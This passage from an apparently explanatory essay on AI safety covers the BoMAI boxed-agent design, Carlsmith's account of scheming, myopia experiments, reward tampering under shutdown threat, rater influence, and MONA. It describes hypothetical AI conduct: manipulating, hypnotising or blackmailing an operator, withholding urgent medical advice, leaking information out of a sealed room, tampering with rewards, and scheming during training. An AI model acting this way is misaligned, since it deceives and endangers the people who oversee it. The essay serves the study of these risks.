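Cohen and colleagues try to produce this belief by giving more prior weight to models in which the outside world is frozen during an episode. An agent that believes such a model sees nothing to gain by intervening in the outside world. The model can still be perfectly accurate, because outside events don't affect the room while the door is shut, so the model can compute them after the episode ends.

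Each model is a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. It has a limited work tape for use during an episode and an unlimited one that it can move along only between episodes. It must output the rewards during the episode, so if a reward depends on later events outside, the machine has to compute those events in advance on the limited tape.

The prior penalizes the memory that a model needs during an episode. Each additional cell of tape multiplies the model's weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. If a model needs 20 more cells than an otherwise similar one, its starting weight is about a millionth of the other's when β = 0.5, and 10⁻²⁰ of it when β = 0.1.

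If two models predict equally well, experience never offsets the prior's penalty on the more complicated one. But a complicated model that keeps predicting better than its rivals eventually overcomes the penalty, because the penalty is fixed and the evidence accumulates. The prior can therefore slow BoMAI's learning without preventing it from eventually adopting a complicated model that it needs.

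### The assumption that carries the safety proof

Cohen and colleagues call a model "benign" if the rewards it predicts for an episode match some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. The match must hold for every possible sequence of actions. An agent that plans with a benign model is unambitious.

Under the safety theorem, the probability that BoMAI uses only benign models from some episode onward approaches 1 as β approaches zero. So for any risk of failure that designers will accept, a small enough β keeps the risk within that level. The theorem doesn't specify how many episodes must pass first.

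The proof depends on what Cohen and colleagues call the Space Requirements Assumption. They assume that if a model predicts very accurately what happens under the agent's actual behavior but is not benign, it needs more memory during an episode than the true model does.

BoMAI's chosen model eventually becomes as accurate as the assumption requires. A model that accurate would need more memory than the true model if it were not benign. But with a severe enough penalty, BoMAI very probably stops choosing models that need more memory than the true one, so the proof concludes that the chosen model will very probably be benign.

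The assumption is intuitive, because representing the room and the outside world should take more memory than representing the room alone. But a model that is slightly wrong about the room could save memory there and use it for a crude picture of the world outside. For the assumption to hold, this tradeoff must become impossible once the permitted error is small enough. Cohen and colleagues don't derive the assumption from anything more basic, and they invite others to study it formally.

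### Looking for evidence on simple control tasks

They also looked for empirical evidence on a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. They tested a looser claim, that modeling a larger environment takes more memory. For each environment, they picked the program that used the least memory among those that scored above the median and used a neural network. They measured memory by the number of units in the network's widest hidden layer, and the environment's size by the number of variables that describe its state. They excluded tasks in which the program sees raw pixels, because this measure of size doesn't work for them.

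In the ten environments that had suitable programs, memory generally increased with the number of state variables. The program for a pendulum with three variables had 8 units in its widest layer, a lunar lander with eight variables needed 64, and a two-legged walker with 24 variables needed 400. But a harder version of the walker with the same 24 variables needed 1,600 units, and a car with only two variables needed 20.

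This is weak support for the assumption. Programmers often choose network sizes for convenience, and the two walkers suggest that a larger network can reflect a harder task as well as a larger world. These networks also mostly choose or rate actions rather than predict what the environment will do next. A better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it. Cohen and colleagues suggest this as the next step but found no data for it, and do not claim to have settled the matter.

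### Breaking the clock

On Hear This Idea, Cohen described how an agent might get around a time limit. Suppose it tries to maximize its reward over the next hour, and a timer signals when the hour is up. If the agent can break the timer, the signal never comes. Whether an hour is safe then depends on how long it would take to break the timer, which may be much less time than conquering the world would take. Cohen thought we might still be fairly comfortable with such a short period, but he considered this an important concern in deciding how farsighted an agent can safely be.

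Whether a broken clock helps the agent depends on how the designer defines the sum of rewards. If the sum includes every reward until the end-of-episode signal comes, each extra step can add to the total. If it covers exactly m steps, stopping the clock adds no more rewards to the sum, but an agent that could make each step last longer would have more real time to carry out a plan.

BoMAI's reward sum has m terms, and the operator cannot reach the computer's hardware during an episode. Prolonging the episode would also keep the door shut, so the agent would gain time inside the room but no way to use it outside. Prolonging the episode would therefore help BoMAI much less than it would help an agent with an internet connection and a one-hour limit.

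### Manipulating the operator

BoMAI can directly influence the operator, who is part of the reward process. It has an incentive to give convincing answers, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognize mistakes. It also has an incentive to keep the operator in the room, because opening the door sets the remaining rewards to zero.

A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* imagined an operator who describes symptoms and asks whether they require emergency treatment. If the correct answer is yes, BoMAI would say no, because a yes would make the operator leave. The commenter suggested that the operator enter one total reward for the episode instead of a reward at each step, which would remove the incentive to prolong the visit.

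The agent could also try to control the operator's mind. One commenter was more than 90 percent confident that hypnosis, or something like it, would be the best way to get reward if episodes and answers were long enough. For example, BoMAI might persuade the operator to adopt a world view that calls for generous rewards. Cohen expected this to be harder than most other tasks, and argued that it would not be a catastrophe anyway, because BoMAI gains nothing from what the operator does after leaving and so has no reason to steer that person toward harm outside. If manipulation did occur, designers could, for instance, add a second person who watches the operator and can end the episode.

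Commenters replied that an idea that captivates the operator might spread outside and do lasting damage, even if BoMAI had never aimed at this. They also worried that if designers block one form of manipulation and try again, they give the agent more chances to hit on a catastrophic form than if they abandon the design after the first failure. Cohen accepted that nobody can rule out side effects, but thought that something as surprising as human extinction was unlikely unless an agent was working toward it. That seems a good reason to fear BoMAI less than an agent with a long horizon, although it is a judgment about likelihood that the theorems don't cover.

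BoMAI could also try blackmail, threatening to cause damage outside the room unless it receives high rewards. Cohen and colleagues consider this more serious than deception, but they doubt the threat would be credible. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room.

They also propose two variants that aim for correct answers. In one, two agents debate in front of the operator inside the sealed room, and both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. This removes the incentive an ordinary debating agent would have to win by seizing power outside the room.

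In the other variant, the operator ends each episode by stating a probability for some event. The agent's score is the logarithm of this probability if the event happens, and the logarithm of one minus the probability if it doesn't. The agent treats the outcome as something it can't influence, so it does best by making the operator a better forecaster. But outside the box, the agent would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with something that predicts better.

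### Leaks from the room

Cohen wrote in the discussion of his post that BoMAI lacks goals in the outside world "if and only if the box is secure". Cohen and colleagues sketch a box that a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a metal cage that blocks radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams that pass through the glass. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure with the operator inside.

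The hardest leak to stop is vibration through the solid support that holds up the glass box. Cohen and colleagues propose to damp the vibrations and mask what remains with random noise. This would keep the leak below a chosen number of bits without eliminating it, and they leave the detailed engineering to others. They also consider exotic channels, such as neutrinos. The operator's body blocks only about one neutrino every few years, so moving around the room would convey very little information.

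Their case assumes that they have listed every way information can travel, but a superhuman agent might know of another. On Hear This Idea, Cohen suggested watching for signs that information is about to escape and ending the episode early if they appear. This works only for kinds of leak the designers thought to monitor. A commenter on the 2019 post argued that the harder the operator is to manipulate, the more reason the agent has to look for a leak, since it will take the easiest route to high reward.

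After a leak, the episode limit still gives some protection, because a takeover would have to finish before the episode ends. But the designers would again have to estimate how long a takeover would take, which the room was supposed to make unnecessary. The agent might also get outside help to prolong the episode.

Another commenter expected the system's owners to disable these safety measures themselves so that they could use the system continuously in the real world. Cohen answered that operators would probably keep the measures if they believed that humanity would otherwise be wiped out. Owners who don't believe this would have a strong commercial reason to disable them.

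### Mistakes early in learning

The safety theorem guarantees safety only eventually, so it allows any finite number of dangerous episodes first. These episodes can be dangerous even if the room is perfectly sealed, because an agent that wrongly expects outside events to change its reward can still persuade the operator to carry out a plan after leaving the room.

Cohen and colleagues offer an informal argument about this period, which they call "hand-waving". BoMAI should soon learn that it gets no more reward in an episode once the door opens, and the mentor could demonstrate this repeatedly. They expect the agent to learn this simple fact well before it knows enough to make elaborate plans in the outside world, which it never observes directly. The argument is plausible for an agent that starts with no knowledge, but less reassuring for one that starts with detailed knowledge of the real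 world.

Letting the mentor handle all the early episodes would not fully solve the problem. In the discussion of an earlier version of the design, Cohen pointed out that BoMAI must also learn to predict the results of its own behavior accurately. The longer the mentor acts in its place, the later BoMAI learns to do this.

The first version of the prior, which penalized computing time instead of memory, shows how distant "eventually" can be. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected that a model could avoid the penalty by computing its predictions for a huge number of episodes in advance. The theorem still held, but the penalty would have had no effect until after more episodes than anyone could ever run. Cohen agreed and changed the prior, and the memory penalty came later.

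### Which of the six assumptions fail

Cohen said on Hear This Idea that a well-engineered version of this setup would probably violate the fifth assumption of the 2022 argument, that an agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably take over. BoMAI can only show text to a person in a sealed room, and no text causes a takeover before the episode ends.

BoMAI's prior also violates the third assumption, that the agent has no large bias against the proximal model. But the bias applies only to models in which outside events affect the episode's reward. It doesn't penalize a model in which reward depends on the number the operator types, regardless of the quality of the work. An agent that plans with this model will manipulate the operator if doing so increases its reward.

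The second assumption, that the agent rationally weighs the value of learning, fails in part. BoMAI plans as if its most probable model were certainly true, so it doesn't consider whether testing rival models against each other is worthwhile. The mentor's episodes provide some tests instead.

A short episode also weakens the fourth assumption, that a test sacrifices little reward. But m can be large, and in an episode of 10,000 steps, a brief test inside the room may take very little of the time the agent cares about.

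The first and sixth assumptions still hold. BoMAI considers every hypothesis a person could express in computable form, and if it becomes as capable as Cohen and colleagues expect, it would probably outwit its operator in any contest. It stays out of the wider world because it expects no reward there. That depends on a cut-off its designers wrote into its program, and a trained system may not have one.

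## Does training on short episodes produce an agent with a short horizon?

BoMAI ignores rewards after the current episode because its designers programmed it to maximize the sum of a fixed number of rewards. A trained neural network contains no such sum unless training happens to produce one. Training scores the network's behavior and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The end of an episode limits which rewards count toward each adjustment, but it doesn't directly limit what the network ends up trying to achieve.

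The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes a model that gets reward for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. The model could learn the goal of getting as many coins as possible in ten minutes, or as many as possible over all time. If it never has a chance to give up coins now for more coins later, both goals lead to the same actions and the same reward.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies this reasoning to several popular predictions about advanced AI. A system that wants reward for its own sake, one with a collection of context-dependent habits, and one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all behave in ways that reinforcement learning favors. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says that very similar behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending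 on the motive behind it. Good performance on ten-minute episodes is therefore weak evidence of a ten-minute horizon. The follow-up also acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them.

### Goals within the episode and beyond it

Carlsmith uses "episode" to mean the "incentivized episode," which extends from an action to the latest consequences that training directly punishes the model for ignoring. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, this episode may be much shorter than six months but can't be longer, because no update to the model could depend on anything that happened later. The "intuitive episode" is whatever natural-seeming unit the designers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The two often coincide, but designers have to check that they do.

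Carlsmith uses "reward-on-the-episode seeker" for a model that understands its training process and wants reward within the incentivized episode for its own sake. The term excludes a model that wants to maximize its reward over all time, and he thinks people often move too quickly from one to the other. He also grants that training might not make reward the model's goal.

Suppose no AI could take over, or secure the reward process, in less than six months. A reward-on-the-episode seeker with shorter episodes would gain nothing by joining an attempt. If it found out other AIs were planning one, and could get more reward in its episode by reporting them, it would do so. A model whose goal extends beyond the episode might support the takeover from the start. It might perform well in training so that people would leave its goal unchanged and give it more power later. Carlsmith calls this "scheming".

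The difference also affects whether people can discover a model's goals. They can expose a reward-on-the-episode seeker by putting it in an episode where bad behavior does bring reward and making sure it knows this, since it then has no reason to hold back. A schemer might still behave well, because it expects to gain more later by keeping people's trust.

A small change in what the model values can remove the time limit. If it wants the reward recorded for this episode never to change, it has a reason to guard the database that stores it indefinitely. BoMAI's design includes a prior that penalizes memory, which is meant to prevent the same problem. Carlsmith, discussing trained models, warns developers to be careful about editing the rewards of finished episodes, because this could teach the model to care about later edits.

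More recent work distinguishes further variants. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* describes an AI that seeks reward for a larger "self", such as every model that shares its weights. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research (January 2026), argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make a range of related motives plausible. One of these motives has a horizon shorter than the episode. According to *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also from Redwood Research (May 2026), an AI might want high reinforcement for each individual action.

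Even clear evidence that a model seeks reward would not show how long its horizon is. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it represents its grader and adapts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model may value the grader's approval for its own sake, or as a way to avoid modification or gain influence later. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* treats the second motive as the strongest reason to expect that reward-seeking would make a model harder to correct during training.

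### Reasons for a learned goal to outlast the episode

Carlsmith thinks a long-term goal could arise because goals don't come with time limits. A model given five minutes to solve a math problem might learn to want the problem solved, and it might still want that after the five minutes are up. A model also may not measure time by the calendar. It might learn that it has 100 clicks or a certain number of simulated steps for a task, and it is unclear how much time that would amount to in the real world, where a user may wait a day between messages.

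However, training penalizes a long-term goal whenever the model gives up reward within the episode to pursue it. If the math model spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, it would score badly. Developers can deliberately create such choices. They could offer the coin collector a few coins now or many after the episode, and adjust its parameters whenever it chose to wait.

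This works best before the model understands its training. A model that understands it and wants coins over all time might take the few coins now to avoid revealing or losing its goal. Its long-term goal then leads it to act in ways that earn high reward in training. Developers would therefore want to know when a model gains this understanding, and to remove long-term goals before then.

Training could also create a long-term goal because scheming scores well. Carlsmith doubts this would be easy. Training changes a model through tiny adjustments, each of which has to improve its score. Extending a model's concern from ten minutes to eleven wouldn't make it a schemer, so the first small step might bring no benefit. He compares this to slightly adjusting the connections in the brain of someone who mostly wants to spend the evening with family, so that they care mostly about the distant future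 instead. But he doesn't rule it out, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve in a model with so many parameters are unreliable.

Human evolution shows that a selection process can produce goals that extend much further into the future than the effects it selects for. Evolution has never favored anyone for the effects of their actions a trillion years later, yet some people care about such effects. Carlsmith takes this to show what can happen but gives it little weight as a forecast, since many reflective people still choose short-term goals.

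Overall, he put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent. This estimate assumes that the model has coherent goals, understands its situation, and is somewhat more capable than humans, and that developers use ordinary methods to train it on varied, long, real-world tasks. He thought training on shorter tasks might reduce the risk. These are judgments about future systems.

### Learners that acted for rewards they were not supposed to count

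Designers can also be wrong about where the incentivized episode ends. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with very simple learners whose own algorithms counted only the current reward.

In the main test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its past self. At each step it cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1.

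| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates gets a reward of 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −1/2. But defection always brings more reward at the current step, so an agent with γ = 0 should defect every time. The agent in the experiment had one adjustable parameter, which set its probability of defecting. A standard learning algorithm with γ = 0 trained it to defect.

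Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and compares them at regular intervals. It replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, then randomly changes the learning rates. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often came to cooperate, although the rewards and the inner algorithm's γ had not changed.

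One cause was that the outer loop had a longer horizon than the learners. It compared them by their reward at the last step of each interval, and a learner earned more on that step if it had cooperated just before, so selection favored cooperation.

This can't explain why cooperation also appeared when the interval was a single step. The likely reason is that the outer loop compares whole policies, and a learner that cooperates now has probably benefited from its own earlier cooperation. A new defector in a population of cooperators gets 1/2 at first, so the outer loop may copy it, but at the next step it gets −1/2, which ranks it below the cooperators. Another experiment, meant to separate the two causes, used an outer loop that adjusted the learner's parameters to raise the total reward over an interval. Cooperation then appeared only with intervals longer than one step.

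Ordinary Q-learning sometimes failed the test even without an outer loop. This algorithm keeps an average of the rewards it has received for each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. In the experiment, it had γ = 0 and acted at random with probability 0.1. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time.

The reward table shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent has been cooperating and switches to defection. The first defection brings a reward of 1/2, but later ones bring −1/2 because they follow other defections. The average for defection falls until cooperation looks better and the agent switches back. Its first cooperative step brings −1, but later ones bring 0, which raises the average for cooperation. The agent learns from averages that reflect what it usually did one step earlier, and it never estimates the future effects of cooperating.

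The Q-learning result depended on a special start, in which the agent had an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and the environment was set as if the agent had just cooperated. Every agent without this start learned to defect. The cooperation it produced lasted, even in longer runs of 50,000 steps.

The researchers also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners through different copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates then raises the reward of whichever learner comes next, so cooperation no longer helps it outrank the others. Under context swapping, cooperation fell almost to the level seen without an outer loop, though with 10 learners and one-step intervals it was still as high as 20 percent.

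Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service, where a recommender could predict clicks more accurately if it changed readers' interests or drove away readers who were hard to predict. The researchers ran 20 trials, with 20 recommenders in each population. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed the readers and their interests faster. It caused more change only among recommenders with more than 60 percent accuracy, which suggests that only fairly capable learners exploited the opportunity. The researchers built these effects on readers into the simulation, so the result doesn't measure how much real news services change their users.

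### What followed from these experiments

The experiments used small learners, and the outer loop was unusually powerful because it copied parameters directly. Carlsmith concludes that designers should examine the details of a training process before assuming it ignores later episodes. As he understands it, ordinary policy-gradient training, which makes actions more likely if they led to high reward within the episode, teaches agents to defect in such dilemmas, at least in some setups.

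Engineers form a kind of outer loop when they try many training methods, keep the ones whose models perform best, and start the next project from there. If a model's early behavior improves its later scores, the engineers' choices could favor models that give up reward in one episode to get more in the next. Carlsmith expects this pressure to be weak compared with the direct adjustments made during training. That seems likely, since engineers choose among far fewer candidates, but the 2020 experiments didn't test it.

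*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a later post by Krueger, proposes giving the prisoner's dilemma test to language models. The test evaluates learning algorithms, whereas a pretrained language model has to find out what its goal is. Researchers could state the goal in a prompt, but the result may depend on the wording. They could instead fine-tune the model in the test environment with γ = 0. If it still cooperated, that would be fairly strong evidence, according to the post, that the model was dangerous. But a capable model might recognize the test, since the original paper is probably in its training data.

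A commenter also objected that a language model might cooperate because it is imitating a person who plans ahead, which is hard to tell apart from the model pursuing its own aims. One suggestion in reply was to move the test far from anything in the training data, for instance by using an invented language. These are proposals, and the post reports no results.

### What "myopic" can mean for a trained agent

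This question is difficult partly because people use "myopic" for several properties. *IID vs Myopia*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes independence between episodes from indifference to later rewards. "IID" stands for "independent and identically distributed", which here means roughly that nothing an agent does in one episode affects the next. When episodes are independent, no strategy that spans several of them can earn more reward, so a learner has no incentive to find one. A myopic agent ignores later rewards even when it could influence them.

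The post describes an agent's concern for the future by the weight its decision at step n gives to the reward at step i. In the strictest kind of myopia, the weight is 1 when i = n and 0 otherwise. In episodic myopia, it is 1 for rewards in the same episode and 0 for the rest.

Training on independent episodes doesn't teach a model to ignore later ones. The model can never trade reward in one episode for reward in the next, so training never penalizes it for being willing to. A long-term goal could therefore go unnoticed until deployment, when one job can affect the next. If episodes were linked, designers could penalize such trades, but an outer loop could also reward them, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma test.

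One commenter on the post complained of having no idea what the author meant by myopia. The author replied that any definition so far was probably too hasty, and that the word was meant to focus attention on a group of related ideas. Another commenter wanted a stricter property, in which an agent's goal concerns only its output, not the output's consequences, because even an agent that cares only about its next reward may manipulate the world to get it.

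*Open Problems with Myopia* argues that myopic training might produce myopic thinking but doesn't guarantee it. It describes a button that gives an agent 1 unit of reward in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that wants only this episode's reward should press it. If an agent refuses, it may be giving up reward now for more later, as a schemer does.

Yet an agent that values only the current episode could also refuse. It might reason that its predecessor thought exactly as it does, so if it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too. If both press, it gets 1 − 10 = −9, and if both refuse, it gets 0. Cohen answered a similar worry about BoMAI by pointing out that BoMAI considers only the causal effects of its actions. BoMAI was designed that way, and a trained model might reason differently. However, a commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* expected current policy-gradient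 methods to train reward-seekers to press in such cases, if they had met similar ones in training.

Uncertainty about the current step could have the same effect. Suppose that pressing takes 10 units from every agent after step 1,000, including the agent that presses, if it is already past that step. An agent that assigns probability p to being past step 1,000 expects 1 − 10p from pressing, so it should refuse if p is above 10 percent. The post mentions a similar case in which an agent that can't tell training from deployment behaves deceptively because it might already be deployed.

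The button test is also unreliable. An agent with a short horizon could have a strange goal, such as not pressing the button, and would then leave it alone without valuing the future at all. And an agent with a long-term goal might press the button if it recognized the test and wanted to look harmless.

A language model can think ahead without valuing the future. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the example of predicting the next move in a chess game, which may require working out replies several moves ahead even if the model cares only about the accuracy of this one prediction. Training can also push a model to look beyond the current word, even if its designer calls each word an episode. Carlsmith notes that the usual design of language models encourages them to do some computation at one word that will help them predict later words.

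### How long are the episodes of current agents?

Chatbot training has often used very short episodes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns from people's judgments of its answers. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) explains that this method generally optimizes the reward for the next response only. Later turns in the conversation don't count towards that reward, even if the response affects what the user says in them.

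Agents that search the web, write programs and use other tools often get no reward until the end of a task. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes this as the standard setup for training on results that a program can check, usually with γ = 1. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) finds that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ to 1, which is possible because every episode ends.

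With γ = 1, the final reward of a long task counts in full toward the return for the first action. If γ were 0.99 and the task took 1,000 steps, the final reward's weight would be only about 0.00004. Developers rarely try values below 1, though *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* suggests them as a way to encourage shorter answers, since a response that finished sooner would receive a larger discounted reward. So discounting does almost nothing to limit the horizon of these systems during training, and any limit has to come from the end of the episode.

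*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) trains small language models with budgets of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and tests some of them with 16,000. A model can therefore work for two to four times as long as its training budget allowed. The paper also shows why developers look for alternatives to a single reward at the end. Only about 0.2 percent of attempts were usable for training with that kind of reward, compared with about 95 percent with the paper's new method.

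*KLong* (2026) trains an agent for tasks that can take more than 12 hours, which it considers too long for reinforcement learning on complete attempts. It divides each attempt into overlapping pieces, and a separate model scores the code for each piece. The time limit increases over successive stages of training. If a piece's score depends only on the code written by the end of that piece, training doesn't directly encourage the agent to sacrifice that score for a better final result. In that case, the agent can learn to do a 12-hour task even though the incentivized episode is shorter.

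An agent can also have a long memory and a short horizon. According to *ECHO* (2026), an agent that uses its tools many times may observe more text than the model can take in at once, so the system has to select what to keep. This helps the agent use information from early in the task, but doesn't change which rewards training counts.

An agent could use notes that persist from one task to the next to influence its later work. The notes would lengthen the incentivized episode only if training credited actions in an earlier task with rewards from a later one. This could happen by accident if developers kept training the system on its interactions with users and treated several linked tasks as one record. An agent that had already learned a long-term goal could use the notes to pursue it even if training did not credit earlier actions this way.

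These examples come from research papers, and some of the models are small, so they don't show how long the largest developers' episodes are. Even a 12-hour episode would be only 1/365 as long as the six months in Carlsmith's example. That would be reassuring if training had produced a reward-on-the-episode seeker and a takeover did take six months, but it wouldn't protect against an agent whose goal extended beyond the episode.

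Carlsmith expects demand for long tasks to lead developers to train on longer episodes. If an episode lasted a month, even a model that cared only about the current episode would have a reason to support a takeover that benefited it within the month. He also suspects, with less confidence, that long episodes make goals beyond the episode more likely, because a model that often reasons about distant consequences has more of the habits needed for scheming.

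Developers could train a model to maximize a company's yearly profit by rewarding each action immediately, according to how they expect it to affect that profit, since they can't wait a year after each of thousands of attempts. The model might learn to pursue the profit itself. Its goal would then extend a year ahead, or further, even though every training episode was short. The developers might also fail to notice if it had learned a different long-term goal that led to the same short-term choices.

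Carlsmith thinks much useful work, including some safety research, needs no long-term goals. A model can look for bugs in a program or run a short experiment, and people can consider the later effects themselves. But developers also want models to avoid causing harm that would occur long after a conversation ends. For example, they want a model to refuse to help a user build a bomb even if the bomb would not go off for ten years.

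## Will a short-horizon agent still tamper with rewards it can reach?

If training does produce an agent that counts only its next few rewards, that agent has nothing to gain from a takeover that needs months of preparation, but it can still hold a 1 in front of the camera and get a higher reward at the next step.

A short horizon can also remove a reason for restraint. An interviewer on Hear This Idea asked Cohen whether an agent too weak for a takeover might still do something smaller but very bad. Cohen doubted it, because "you get shut off if you do anything that looks bad", which makes this a poor way to maximize long-term reward. This reasoning applies only if the agent counts the rewards it would lose by being shut off. If its horizon is an hour and its operators need a day to react, the shutdown would come too late to affect any reward it cares about.

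### How the threat of shutdown loses its force

Take another illustration with invented numbers. An agent gets 0.8 per step for honest work. If it tampers, it gets 1 per step until its operators notice, D steps later, and switch it off for good. With a discount factor of γ and no fixed end, honest work is worth 0.8/(1 − γ) and tampering is worth (1 − γ^D)/(1 − γ). Tampering is therefore better when

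γ^D < 0.2

If the operators take ten steps to notice, the agent tampers when γ is below about 0.85, an effective horizon of about seven steps. With γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward is 80 for honest work and 9.6 for tampering, so the threat of shutdown deters the agent.

In the discounting illustration, where honest work also earned 0.8, the agent began to prepare a 1,000-step takeover once its effective horizon passed 720 steps. With a horizon between 7 and 720 steps, it works honestly, because it looks far enough ahead to lose something in a shutdown but not far enough to gain by removing the people who could order one. A designer might aim for this range, but it can be narrow. If operators took 100 steps to notice tampering and the agent could also prepare a takeover in 100 steps, the range would run only from about 63 to 73 steps. If nobody ever notices the tampering, it earns more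 than honest work at every horizon, including γ = 0.

An agent that counts all the rewards in an episode equally gains by tampering near the end. With 1,000 steps left, it would earn 10 by tampering immediately and 800 by working honestly throughout. If it works honestly for 990 steps and tampers for the last ten, it earns 802. The operators react just as the episode ends, when a shutdown can only take away rewards from later episodes, which the agent doesn't count.

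People can deter such an agent only by acting within its horizon. Suppose the operators sometimes catch tampering before they issue the next reward, and give a reward of 0 when they do. An agent with γ = 0 would work honestly as long as their chance of catching it was above 20 percent. Checking the logs the following week would not affect its choice. The check might well reveal the tampering, though, because the agent has no reason to hide anything from an inspection after its horizon.

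### Gambling near the horizon

Short horizons can also make an agent reckless. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents whose budgets grow and shrink with their rewards. An agent has to stop when its budget reaches zero, so it never bears a loss larger than its remaining budget. They call this condition limited liability. A bankrupt firm that leaves others with its debts is in a similar position.

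In their example, an AI assistant's budget is the user's patience, and the user ends the conversation when it runs out. The assistant can give three kinds of answer. The last column shows what each is worth to an assistant with a budget of 10 and one round left.

| Answer | Possible rewards | Average reward | Average the assistant counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
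| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant picks the very detailed answer, although the moderate one is better for the user on average. Raising the penalty for a disaster from 100 to 1,000 would not change this choice, because the assistant counts only the first 10.

When many rounds remain, a disaster also forfeits all the later rewards, so the assistant becomes careful. In calculations by Jarne Ornia and colleagues, an agent with a low budget stops making the risky choice when its horizon grows from 100 to 200 steps. They assume perfect planners that know all the odds, and running out of budget is not quite the same as an operator trying to switch the agent off. But the incentive is the same in both cases, since an agent near the end of its horizon has few rewards left to lose.

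### Influencing the people who give the reward

The people who judge an agent's work are part of its reward process, so an agent that changes their tastes instead of improving its work is tampering. Researchers have disagreed about whether short horizons prevent this. Some recommended short horizons, others described one-step agents that still had a reason to influence people, and one suggested that a longer horizon could remove some of these reasons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* reconciles these views by separating three effects of changing the horizon.

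A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing someone's mind takes 20 steps, an agent trained with a horizon of 10 steps can't carry out the whole plan during training.

With a longer horizon, the later rewards from influencing a person can also outweigh an initial loss. The paper describes Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories, and a system that can show him some. The first exposure gives the system a reward of −100 but turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure gives +100. The system's total reward is therefore zero after two steps and positive from the third step on. The paper also proves a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change only once and never change back. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than without it, influencing the person becomes the best policy at a long enough horizon.

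However, a short-horizon agent can overlook the later downsides of influencing users. Clickbait raises a reader's engagement now but lowers their trust in later recommendations. A recommender that counts only the next click would choose clickbait every time, while one that also counts the later loss of trust would avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

The paper concludes that no choice of horizon is sure to remove every incentive to influence people. The incentive also depends on when people give their judgment. If Bob rates the system only after it has changed him, he approves of the very first exposure, so even a one-step horizon gives the system an incentive to influence him. The paper compares this with the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people judge answers they have already read. Flattery or an authoritative tone can raise the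 rating within a single reply.

### How MONA works

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", which combines a one-step horizon with an overseer who looks further ahead. The overseer supplies the foresight because a purely myopic agent would be of little use for tasks in which early steps bring later benefits.

The Google DeepMind researchers use "reward hacking" for any undesired behavior that earns a high reward, including both tampering and the use of loopholes. MONA targets only what they call multi-step hacks, which need at least two steps that would not have earned the reward separately.

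In state s, an ordinary agent picks the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + expected later rewards

while a MONA agent picks the one that maximizes

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Here A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. In training, a program cuts each recorded run into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and updates the agent as if every step were a complete episode.

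If an agent can do something at step 1 that lets it cheat at step 5, ordinary training passes some of the credit for the reward at step 5 back to step 1. MONA doesn't, so the preparation is rewarded only if the overseer approves of it. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this using a causal diagram. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, but a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate state, reward and approval. A MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current step.

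### Language models that made their own tests easy

In one of the researchers' environments, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, which a second model scored for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. It then wrote a program, and most of its reward came from the share of its own tests that the program passed. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. The model was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

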